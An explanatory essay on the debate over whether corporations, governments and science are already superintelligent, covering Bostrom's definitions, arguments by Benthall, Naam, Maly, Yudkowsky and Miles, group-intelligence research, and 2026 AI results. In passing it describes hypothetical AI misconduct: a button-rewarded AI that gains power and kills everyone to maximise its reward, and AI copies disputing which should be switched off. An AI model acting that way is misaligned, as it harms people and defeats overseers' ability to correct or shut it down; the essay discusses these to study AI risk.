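# Scott Alexander's "Things That Are Not Superintelligences" and the claim that corporations are already superintelligent

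## The claim that corporations, governments and science are already superintelligent

"Things That Are Not Superintelligences" is an essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He published it around the end of 2015. Alexander rejects the claim, often made in reply to people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, that corporations, governments and the scientific community are already superintelligences, so a machine superintelligence would be nothing new.

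Alexander was also writing about AI risk on the blog that December. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he argued that whether the new laboratory OpenAI was wise to plan on sharing its work openly depended on how AI would improve. If AI improves slowly from below human ability to above it, there will probably be many roughly equal systems, and people will have time to adjust them until they cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in ability out of proportion to the research that went into it. The claim about corporations bears on this fear because some people who make it cite large firms as superhuman intelligences that have improved themselves for decades without a hard takeoff.

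### What counts as a superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied most of the vocabulary for this debate. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Wilks (2019) noted that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague, but it still requires breadth. A pocket calculator does long division better than any human, but it doesn't qualify because it can do little besides arithmetic.

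Bostrom then distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or group. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, rather than just faster or with more minds.

AISafety.info's introductory AI safety article, *Are corporations superintelligent?*, says that corporations come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, but that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. By his definition, no existing company can qualify, because today's companies are among the groups that a collective superintelligence would have to outperform. People who call Intel or the United States a superintelligence use a lower standard, which requires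 only that it outperform any single human. Much of the disagreement is about which standard to use.

The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean cognitive ability, or it can mean the ability to achieve goals by any available means. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding prefers to talk about goal achievement and interprets a "superintelligence" as a super goal achiever. A firm with factories, patents and a hundred thousand staff looks much stronger when measured by its ability to achieve goals than by anything like an IQ test. The writers below mostly mean goal achievement.

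### The case for organizations

Sebastian Benthall set out the most orderly version on LessWrong, a forum where many of the people worried about AI discussed their ideas. His post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, starts from the case for AI risk as he understood it from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two prominent advocates of it. He reconstructs their reasoning roughly like this:

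1. Machine intelligence is getting smarter.
2. An intelligence far enough above the human level will try to improve its own mind, since a better mind helps with almost any goal, and will become extremely powerful and hungry for resources.
3. If it is not sufficiently human-like or friendly, the result could be disastrous.
4. Machine intelligence is unlikely to be human-like or friendly unless people take precautions.

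Steps 2 and 3 would apply to any sufficiently capable intelligence, whatever it is made of. So Benthall replaces machines with organizations in the argument and asks whether it still holds. He defines an organization as a group of people who coordinate in some way, plus the information technology they use to do it.

He begins with goals. Economists routinely model organizations as having preference functions, which rank outcomes consistently from better to worse. Organizations also have a great deal of "optimization power", the forum's phrase for the capacity to achieve one's goals across a wide range of circumstances. For a company, the obvious goal is profit. DeWitt, in *The other superintelligence*, extends the point to countries and cultures, which he says also form complex goals that no individual knows in full. If no single member could state a country's goals, it becomes harder to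 treat them as just the goals of whoever is in charge.

The claim is most plausible when it is about performance. No individual could design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of shops at once, to use two examples from AISafety.info. Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, made the general point in 2010, in a passage that Vinding quotes at length. Naam wrote that greater-than-human intelligences are all around us. He described them as groups of people who collaborate, often electronically and almost always with the help of software and huge online stores of knowledge, and who advance science and technology in ways that no unaided individual can. His description fits the scientific community at least as well as it fits any firm.

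Muehlhauser had resisted this point in a conversation that Benthall quotes. He defined a superhuman intelligence as an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to reach their goals, from theorem proving to social manipulation to composing music. Some companies are better than the median person at drilling for oil, but none is better than people at everything. Companies are also limited by their members' brains, which have to fit inside skulls, "whereas you can have an AI that is the size of a warehouse".

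Benthall replies to each part of this, though he admits he is asserting his position without much argument. He argues that an entity's intelligence should be judged only by the skills relevant to its own goals, so an oil company's inability to write a string quartet doesn't matter. Many organizations are also quite good at AI research, or pay others to do it. As for skulls, an organization's computing power includes its members' brains and possibly warehouses of digital computers.

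This last reply shows how much the claim depends on his definition. If an organization includes its computers, any AI that a company builds and runs adds to the company's intelligence, and a company that owned a machine superintelligence would be superintelligent by definition. This makes the claim very hard to refute, but it also makes it less clear that the claim is about groups of people.

Organizations also outlast the people in them. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968, and the company outlived both. As its engineers retired, new ones learned from the designs and procedures they left behind. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website of the intellectual salon Edge, describes corporations as nonhuman autonomous entities that already operate in society with the legal rights of humans and carry out their missions "without love or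 care for human beings".

Naam's argument has most to offer on self-improvement, the step that matters most to people who fear a takeoff. His example is Intel, which uses large teams of people and computers to design its next generation of microprocessors. Faster chips make the design computers more powerful, so they can run more sophisticated simulations, and the design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip. The next chip is better as a result, and the cycle starts again. People who fear a takeoff expect the same loop from an AI that writes better AI. Benthall mentions more ordinary forms of self-improvement, such as an organization raising money to buy computing power, fund AI research, and hire analysts to improve its decisions.

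The remaining argument concerns control. In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), the writer Tim Maly argued that corporations are broadly very good at making sure their needs are met, and he suspected that they were getting better at it. As evidence, he said that the American left and right agreed on almost nothing except that the influence of money had corrupted politics, and that neither side seemed able to do much about it. DeWitt makes a similar claim about countries, which no individual can stop. The Edge essay presents governments as even harder to restrain, because they write their own laws and even the best of them have resorted to torture when they thought their survival was at stake.

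Together, these steps describe an agent that has its own goals, is more capable than any person, lives indefinitely, can improve itself and is hard to switch off. This is quite close to what AI safety researchers worry about. The idea also had some appeal among people who took AI risk seriously. In the LessWrong thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, which collected the best arguments against AI risk, one participant found Naam's discussion of corporations "somewhat persuasive". The participant thought that whether corporations were superintelligences was a question of degree, and could imagine them improving themselves in more and more ways without ever producing a singularity or taking over the world.

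People still make this claim. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl says superintelligence is already all around us and gives corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples.

### What its holders conclude

People who accept this claim agree very little about what to do. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, restates the argument that corporations are a kind of misaligned superintelligence because they can think about the world in general, outperform individuals across a range of cognitive tasks, and have goals that differ from humanity's. He observes that people who accept this argument tend to disagree about what follows from it, mostly along political lines. Three conclusions are common.

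**AI will be no more dangerous than corporations are.** Naam is the clearest advocate of this view. He argued in 2010 that Intel and Google have the feedback loop that is supposed to produce an explosion, yet no explosion has followed. Google's revenue, workforce and stock of servers were all still growing, but at a falling percentage rate, and he said the same of Intel and most technology companies past a certain size. He argued that positive feedback is powerful but negative feedback also sets in and slows growth, so neither superintelligence nor the ability to improve oneself always leads to a runaway. He returned to the theme in "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", which he put on his own site in May 2015. According to *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), it also ran as a guest post on the novelist Charles Stross's blog.

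Vinding extends Naam's reasoning from companies to the world economy. Even a giant company is a small part of that economy and depends on it entirely. If a million times as many agents suddenly started working on better software, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as hardware production and energy. On this view, whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can grow explosively.

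The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar conclusion about safety. According to Benkard, who disagrees with him, Hanson repeatedly argues that corporations are already self-optimizing superhuman intelligences and do not appear to be destroying the world.

The Edge essay describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, mostly while obeying the law. It argues that boards already delegate power and will delegate more of it to computers as computers improve. Early superintelligent machines will be expensive to run, so they will have to pay for themselves under the rules of capitalist society, by selling products that people want. A world of machine-run companies would therefore be much like the present one, but with cheaper goods and more leisure. The essay expects states to operate the first superintelligent machines, however, and considers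 this far more hazardous, because states compete through taxation, legislation and war instead of by making things.

**Corporations are the real danger.** Maly starts with a thought experiment in which people reward an AI by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI behaves well until it has enough power to kill everyone and install a machine that presses the button very fast. The problem is that its goal was close to helping people but not identical to it. "We already have one of those," Maly writes. For a long time the best way to make a profit was to invent things and improve customers' lives, so the pursuit of profit looked benign. Then firms became strong enough to profit by reshaping the world to suit themselves instead. He says he threw these thoughts together hastily, and he adds "about a million caveats" about racism, sexism and colonialism, which make any tally of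 the benefits of profit-seeking hard to defend. His aim was to compare the AI people fear with the corporations they already face.

Benthall's conclusion is closer to Maly's than his title suggests. He argues that if superhuman organizations exist and are working to enhance their own powers, and if the rest of the argument for AI risk is sound, people should worry about any organization whose motives are so unlike a human's that it is, in his word, "mean". His only reason for not worrying about the singularity is that he thinks the thing to worry about is already here. After Alexander's essay, Stross and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took up the comparison and brought it to a much wider public. In his reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander agreed that corporations and future superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers",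 processes that push towards a goal without sharing human values.

**Corporations are precedents to learn from.** This conclusion doesn't depend on which danger is greater. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, published in January 2016 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, treats human institutions as evidence about AI. How institutions form, and how sensitive their behavior is to starting conditions, may help predict what similarly built AIs or systems of AIs will do. The evidence would be especially useful if people have, in some cases, already solved the problem of controlling an institution or giving it the right values.

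*The UFAI among us*, another LessWrong post (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), draws a more hopeful lesson from the law. Corporations differ from people in their bodies and needs, yet the ethics that govern them resemble human ethics. The post argues that this is because values are a predictable response to competition at a given level of intelligence, whatever the hardware. If so, the rules societies have worked out for corporations are a good first guide to the values AIs will have.

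Others are more interested in building better groups. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, complains that humans have been able to make useful superintelligences for about 100,000 years by getting together, but have hardly ever designed one on purpose. He expects easy gains because most are ad hoc and many are dumb. Weyl, in the Harvard Gazette article, applies the idea to engineering, arguing that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable. He adds that such systems are not much use, since they have no place in production or human participation.

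## Alexander's argument that they are not: speed, coordination and quality of thought

The arguments credited to Alexander here come from his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), not the 2015 essay. The FAQ, an introduction for general readers loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, explains what a superintelligence could do that people can't. Other critics have compared corporations with superintelligences point by point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could be catastrophic, listed the differences in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas. Miles's video and the AISafety.info article discuss many of the same differences.

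Yudkowsky agrees that a firm can be far better than any individual at some kinds of thinking, and says the best airliner Boeing can design is probably far superior to the best that one Boeing engineer could. He also says corporations have general intelligence, understand large-scale strategy, and can model people's psychology and deceive them, because they are made of humans who can do all this. But he objects to calling them superintelligent because they don't think any faster than their members, and because putting many people together increases the amount of work done much more than it improves their best idea.

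### Speed

Yudkowsky says that "speed does not parallelize". Ten thousand engineers can follow ten thousand trains of thought at once, but each engineer still thinks at the usual speed. AISafety.info gives the example of an operating system, which no number of people could program in one minute.

Miles explains why by comparing two jobs. Adding up a thousand numbers is a parallel task, meaning different workers can do parts of it at the same time. Ten people can each add a hundred numbers, and then someone adds the ten totals. Simulating a thousand seconds of some process is a serial task, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, so whoever simulates the hundredth second has to wait for the ninety-ninth. Most real work is a mixture of the two.

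An invented example, not one of Alexander's, shows how much the mixture matters. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, and 90% of it is parallel. A firm puts 10,000 people on it. They get through the parallel part in about two hours, but the serial part still takes 100 days, so the firm finishes just under 10 times faster than one person would. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

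speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the parallel share of the work and N is the number of workers. When p is 0.9, even an unlimited workforce can finish at most 10 times faster than one worker. A single mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human speeds up both the serial and parallel parts and finishes in one day. The 10,000 people could match it only if the serial part were less than a thousandth of the project.

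This comparison is a little unfair to the firm, because the serial part may not all be thinking. If the firm spends those 100 days waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, the fast mind has to wait too and finishes no sooner.

The same caveat applies to an example in the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Alexander compares the hardware behind AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer and about 200 times more powerful. He imagines an AI as capable as Einstein that makes one revolutionary discovery every five years on AlphaGo's hardware. On TaihuLight it could have the same thoughts 200 times faster and make a discovery about every nine days. Einstein suits the example because he did much of his best work with pencil and paper. Someone who ran drug trials would gain much less from faster thinking.

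Organizations can still get a great deal done in a given time. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system does in a given period, from latency, the time it takes to process one item. Posting a hard disk has high throughput, because the disk holds so much data, but it takes a long time to arrive. A dial-up connection has low latency but also low throughput. Corporations are like the disk, and Miles thinks their slow reactions are a big part of why people can control them, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. A software superintelligence could combine high throughput with low latency.

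### Coordination

Amdahl's law also assumes that workers never have to talk to each other. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 people and 499,500 for 1,000, so the larger group has 100 times as many people but about 11,000 times as many pairs.

Firms deal with this through hierarchy. If every manager has ten subordinates, a firm of about a thousand people needs only about a thousand reporting lines. But a message between two junior employees in different divisions may pass through five other people, each of whom can delay, shorten or distort it.

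The conversations are also slow. A commenter on Benthall's post estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits of information per second, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million. These figures are rough, but the gap is around five orders of magnitude. A brain whose parts communicated as slowly as committee members do would think poorly. The commenter concluded that organizations "do more, not better".

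Benthall replied that modern companies don't depend on people talking. Whenever a customer of the pharmacy chain CVS swipes a loyalty card when buying toothpaste, the company collects data and mines it for patterns to decide on prices and what to stock. The commenter answered that this avoids the bottleneck by removing people from the process. The commenter added that the results are then only as good as the algorithms, and that once the algorithms approach human ability, the company has an AI. This answer seems right as a response to the claim that groups of people are superintelligent, but it doesn't refute Benthall, because he counted an organization's computers as part of it from the start.

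People who understand each other perfectly still want different things. Yudkowsky points out that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of being personally prosecuted, and that employees won't do literally anything to keep their company alive. An AI could run copies of itself that all had the same goal. It could also copy what it had learned, whereas training a second programmer to understand complicated software takes about as long as training the first. Benthall noted that organizations have many ways to encourage loyalty, such as bonuses, stock options and national identity. Another participant in the same discussion took the number of methods as a sign that each worked badly.

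Some commenters also cited research by the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleague Luis Bettencourt, who examined more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because profit per employee doesn't measure thinking, and a company can grow more powerful while its profit per employee falls. Benthall made roughly this reply, and added that an AI might face similar diminishing returns.

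One skeptic in that discussion argued that very fast copies of an AI would have to communicate over network links that were very slow compared with their thoughts, and that they might disagree about which of them should be switched off. This is a fair objection to an AI that works as many copies. But Yudkowsky says a machine could also put its extra computing power into one very large mind with fast internal connections, which no firm can do by hiring people. Nobody knew in 2016 how much the extra size would help, but Alexander thought it would probably help quite a bit, because bigger brains are associated with greater intelligence both across species and among humans.

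### The quality of the best idea

Even with perfect communication, a group is limited to the ideas its members can have. AISafety.info says that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, and that Einstein succeeded because he "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level". This is a thought experiment, and Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who introduced him to the geometry he needed. But it is hard to see how the ten thousand would have divided up the work.

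Games are a clearer example. Yudkowsky imagines a corporation the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when no program could beat a top professional, so it couldn't buy one that would. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that employee, and it would lose to the world champion. Miles makes the same point about the strategy game StarCraft, which people still played better than computers when he made his video. A firm could hire the world's best player, but a team of fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to a single very good one.

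Hiring specialists doesn't solve this problem. A rocket company can employ one person who understands engines and another who understands aerodynamics, and together they know more than any individual could. Miles says that this makes the company's intelligence superhumanly broad, but that in each subject the company is no smarter than its best expert.

He then tries the most favorable arrangement he can think of, in which everyone suggests an idea and the group always picks the best. He models the quality of one person's ideas as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. By his account, the best idea from 100 people averages about 125, and the best from 1,000 people about 135. These figures are too low for the distribution he describes. The correct averages are:

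| People suggesting ideas | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | about 228 |

Groups do better than Miles said, but he was right about diminishing returns. The first nine extra people add 31 points, while going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only 15. Everyone on Earth would come up with something that one person would almost never think of, but it would still be an idea that some human had.

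Miles says real groups do worse than this because people tend to have the same ideas and because somebody has to recognize which idea is best. His example is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol. A commentator at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be close to decisive. If an employee of the Go-playing corporation had suggested it, the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it.

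This second limit matters less where a group can easily test ideas. Most physicists could not have invented general relativity, but they could compare its predictions with what astronomers saw. Science is arguably the strongest of the supposed superintelligences because scientists can use such tests to accept an idea that nearly everyone thought was wrong. A board deciding whether to buy a rival gets only one try, and it learns whether it was right after it has spent the money.

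Yudkowsky's more demanding test is whether an agent is instrumentally efficient, meaning so good at choosing actions that an observer can't find a better way to the agent's own goal. Modern chess programs pass this test against nearly all human players, who should assume they have overlooked something if they think they see a better move. Corporations fail it because people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. Yudkowsky thinks companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. He adds that share prices often fall after a company does something stupid, which means investors saw a mistake that management had missed.

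The test shows how far companies are from the kind of mind that worries Yudkowsky, one whose plans nobody could improve on or reliably foresee. It can't show that companies are no smarter than people, because no person is instrumentally efficient either, and outsiders who think they know better than a company are often wrong.

Alexander illustrates a difference in quality with humans and lions. He says tigers may be a little bigger and stronger than lions, but enough lions could probably beat them. Humans, by contrast, keep lions in zoos, and no lion will ever understand how. He worries that a superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage over people.

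The example also supports the other side. A pride of lions would beat one unarmed person. Humans dominate lions because they have guns, fences and governments, which they built in groups over many generations. Alexander raises this objection and replies that a superintelligence would have all of human civilization to manipulate. That may answer the objection that a lone AI would be harmless, but it leaves open how much of the human advantage comes from individual minds and how much from organization.

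A reader of the AISafety.info article argued that many human-level minds, if organized cleverly enough, might emulate a greater mind, and perhaps even a faster one. The first claim is right in principle, since Einstein's brain understood physics even though none of its neurons did. The second is much harder to believe. People passing notes could imitate the workings of a better mind, but each step would take at least as long as a person needs to read one note and write another, so the resulting mind would be extremely slow.

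MacIver expects firms to make easy gains, but Yudkowsky is much less hopeful that they can find such an arrangement. Few companies even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. He suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company also can't rewrite the brains that do most of its thinking, and he believes attempts to improve how it thinks tend to create bureaucracy that slows it down.

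Bureaucracy does improve work, but it mostly raises the quality of the worst work rather than the best. A commenter on Benthall's post observed that the staff of a McDonald's probably couldn't work out how to run a restaurant from scratch, but they can reliably produce an acceptable hamburger by following instructions from headquarters.

Benthall thought that organizations already improve their own thinking. For example, when a software company improves its bug tracker, its developers can make the next improvement more easily. His critics agreed that this happens but said the effect was too weak to sustain itself. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.1. One critic put companies well below 1 and a dangerous AI above it, though neither side had measured the number for a company. Another participant objected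 that the whole economy already grows exponentially, by a few percent a year.

### Breadth and degree

Muehlhauser objects that companies lack breadth, since none is as good as people at just about everything. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, fails the same test as a pocket calculator does, because each can do only one thing. When Benthall published their conversation, Muehlhauser replied that he had stipulated his definition of intelligence and wasn't going to argue about it.

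Benthall answered that skills take resources to maintain, so a generally intelligent machine with narrow goals would do well to discard the ones it didn't need, and asked whether it would then stop being intelligent or stop being dangerous. A commenter replied that generality is the ability to learn new skills, whichever ones an agent already has. Benthall accepted this and applied it to organizations: if an organization needs someone who can play the flute better than most people, it hires a flute player.

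Alexander's best reply is probably that hiring gives a company a broader range of skills than a person has, but not better-than-human ones. A company can acquire almost any human skill within weeks, which makes it at least as general as a person, but if it hires a flute player, that player still plays at a human level. Muehlhauser's definition of a superhuman intelligence requires both breadth and superhuman quality.

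The remaining objection is that the difference is a matter of degree, as the participant in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* thought. If firms are faster than individuals at some tasks and better at others, any line between them and a superintelligence looks arbitrary. Yudkowsky regards this as the continuum fallacy, which treats two things as the same because there are intermediate cases between them. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man needs to stop being bald. He proposes checking abilities one at a time instead of arguing about the word "superintelligence". On his list, corporations do well on generality and highly parallel work, and badly on speed, efficiency and the ability to redesign their own thinking. Someone could accept that list and still call a corporation a weak superintelligence, as long as they don't assume it has the missing abilities.

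Computers make the checking harder. In the comments on Alexander's reply to Chiang, one reader asked whether Amazon's employees could together beat AlphaGo Zero, a later and stronger version of AlphaGo. Another answered that a corporation as large as Alphabet, Google's parent company, could do it by building an AI. The first reader meant people playing without an AI, the second let the company use one, and each was right on those terms. Miles avoids the problem by assuming that corporations don't use AI, which keeps his comparison simple but is true of fewer and fewer companies.

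## How well groups think compared with individuals and with AI systems

Yudkowsky's imaginary corporation that plays Go has a real counterpart in chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played a game over the internet against thousands of volunteers, who voted on each of their moves. They lost, but came close to a draw.

### Kasparov versus the World

Microsoft hosted the game. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Microsoft posted Kasparov's move at three in the afternoon, along with recommendations from four young coaches. People had until nine the next morning to vote, and the World played the move with the most votes.

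About 5,000 people voted on a typical move in Kasparov's game against the World. According to Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts. Nielsen (2007), in *Kasparov versus the World*, reports that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves.

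Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, held the team together. On move 10 she proposed a queen move, new to chess, that she had been studying for over a week. Kasparov called it "a great move". She also kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so people didn't waste time on ideas already refuted. Much stronger players began sending her their analysis, including Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship during a break from the game. From move 10 to move 50 the World played Krush's recommendation every time, twice by a margin of less than one percentage point.

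Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that he had put more energy into this game than into any other. Later computer analysis showed that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. The World lost the draw on move 54. Etienne Bacrot, one of the other coaches, recommended a queen move that would have held it, but Krush and others on the bulletin board preferred to give up a pawn, and the voters followed them. Four moves later, an email from Krush failed to reach Microsoft in time, so the World missed its toughest remaining defense. This caused a lot of bitterness, but Kasparov already had a forced win. The World resigned in October, four months after the game began.

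Nielsen thinks the World played better than any of its members could have, and arguably better than any player in history except Kasparov at his best. He notes that an earlier world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had crushed a World team that lacked this kind of coordination. The team that played Kasparov was clearly better than Krush alone, since he would normally have beaten her easily. It's harder to say whether it was better than Khalifman would have been with a whole day for each move, because nobody played that game. Both sides used chess programs, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two human assistants.

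Yudkowsky had cited the result as evidence for the opposite view, that adding people to a problem adds little thinking power. He later published a correction saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's forum during the game. Yudkowsky thought this weakened the evidence but did not quite invalidate it. Kasparov said afterwards that he had followed the discussion and used it to his advantage. The World had a handicap that a company planning in private would not have, because Kasparov could see which replies worried his opponents and which ones they had overlooked.

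Even so, the game is weaker evidence about large groups than it seems. Around 50,000 people voted at some point, but most of them chose between moves analyzed by Krush, the bulletin board regulars and a few grandmasters, so the game was closer to a test of one good committee than of 50,000 minds. The decisive mistake also fits Miles's argument that a group has to recognize its best idea as well as have it, since the drawing move had been proposed and the World voted for a different one.

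### Experiments on small groups

Psychologists have compared groups and individuals under more controlled conditions for about a century. AI Impacts surveyed some of the older experiments and found that groups mostly did better. In a 1932 experiment, Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

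Some of the advantage may be simple arithmetic. Suppose each person has a probability p of solving a puzzle alone, and a group of n people succeeds whenever at least one of them could have solved it. The group's chance of success is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person in five can solve the puzzle, a group of four will solve it 59% of the time, even if nobody in the group thinks any better than they would on their own. This alone may explain Shaw's results.

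A fairer test compares a group with the best of the same number of people working separately. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues ran such a test with 760 students, as Jarrett (2006) recounts in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*. The students had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, and then guessed part of the code. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports that groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals.

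This is a point in favor of groups, and Miles's model, in which a group picks the best idea any member has, doesn't predict it. The students probably built on each other's equations and caught each other's errors. But groups of five did no better than groups of three. Taylor and Faust found a similar limit in 1952 with problems like the game Twenty Questions. According to AI Impacts, groups in that study beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

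Researchers have also studied whether some groups are generally smarter than others, as some people are. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, about as much as general intelligence does in tests of individuals, and the next factor accounted for only 18%.

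The factor also predicted how well a group played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of the group's members had a correlation of 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, and the intelligence of its smartest member did not predict performance either. A second study, of 152 groups, produced a similar factor. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

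Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples containing 1,359 groups. Woolley or her co-authors reproduced the factor each time they tried, but independent attempts all failed at least in part. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably. The factor's correlation with performance on a separate task averaged 0.26 across the studies that measured it, about half the correlation Woolley's team had found for checkers.

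The critics don't agree on an alternative. In experiments by Bates and Gupta, members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, according to *High-performing teams* (2024). That would make group intelligence mostly individual intelligence added up. But Rowe and colleagues found almost no correlation between average IQ and group performance in the studies they could check, although three earlier reviews had put the correlation at 0.28.

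About a month after that review, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported strong support for the factor across 22 studies with 5,279 people in total. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. The sample is large, but Woolley and Thomas Malone, who both worked on the original paper, were among the co-authors, so the study doesn't resolve the complaint about independent replication.

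This dispute matters less for Alexander's question than the name "collective intelligence" suggests, because the factor ranks groups only against other groups. It could be real even if every group in the sample thought worse than a clever individual.

### From five people to 100,000

A firm with 100,000 employees is 20,000 times larger than the biggest group in these experiments, but the main problem with applying the results to firms is that firms don't work like larger versions of these groups. Laughlin's students all worked on the same puzzle. A firm that saw no benefit from groups larger than three would put three people on each puzzle and have about 33,000 teams. The plateau is therefore a reason to expect little from a very large meeting, but it is almost no evidence of how much the whole firm can do.

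The experiments also leave out most of the advantages of organizations. The students couldn't hire an expert, train for ten years, consult an archive or fire anyone. But five people around a table also don't have to pass information through several layers of management, and they have no departments competing for a budget. Letter puzzles therefore can't show whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks in a large company.

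AI Impacts left open whether there are tasks at which large organizations can't be arbitrarily better than one person, or at which they are still worse than one person. It gave writing by committee as a possible example of the second. The evidence suggests that a small, well-run group can beat its best member at some problems, and that organizations get most of their further advantage from doing many things at once. This supports Alexander's side on quality of thought, but only weakly, because experimenters have hardly tested the large organizations the argument is about.

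### Speed and quality in AI systems

The AI side of the comparison was hypothetical in 2015, but by 2026 AI systems were doing work that people could compare with the output of companies and of science.

Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated the software tool Bun into the programming language Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. An engineer who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost 19 days just to read the original.

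No individual programmer could match that, but a large company might come closer. Translating a program is mostly a parallel task, since the old version shows what the new one should do and different programmers can take different files. A few hundred of them could share the work, although they might spend much of the 11 days agreeing on how to do it. So the example is good evidence that AI gives one person the throughput of a big team, but weaker evidence about serial thinking, where Alexander argues that a team can't keep up at all.

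Mathematics is a better test of quality, because a correct proof settles whether an answer is right and mathematicians had already spent decades on the best-known open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, says that AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. One was on the unit distance problem, which is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. In August an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

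In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder tried to measure the overall change. He found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The annual rate had risen more than sixtyfold.

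In 2026, AI systems overtook the mathematical community on the problems it discussed most. Even if that community was a superintelligence in 2025, this is hard to reconcile with the view that AI would add nothing new to a world that already had science. It doesn't show that the AI systems have the breadth that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from better thinking rather than speed. A fast system can try many approaches and, when proofs are easy to check, discard the failures. If AI were succeeding through brute search, one might expect it to do best at counterexamples, since a single case can refute a conjecture. Djbinder found no sign of this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Some AI proofs may still have come from persistence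 rather than an idea no human could have had, and counting solved problems can't distinguish the two.

### Teams of AI agents

The AI results are weakest on coordination. Yudkowsky expected copies of an AI to avoid many of a company's internal problems because they would all have the same goal. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of identical Claude models given a shared goal still behaved worse than one model working alone.

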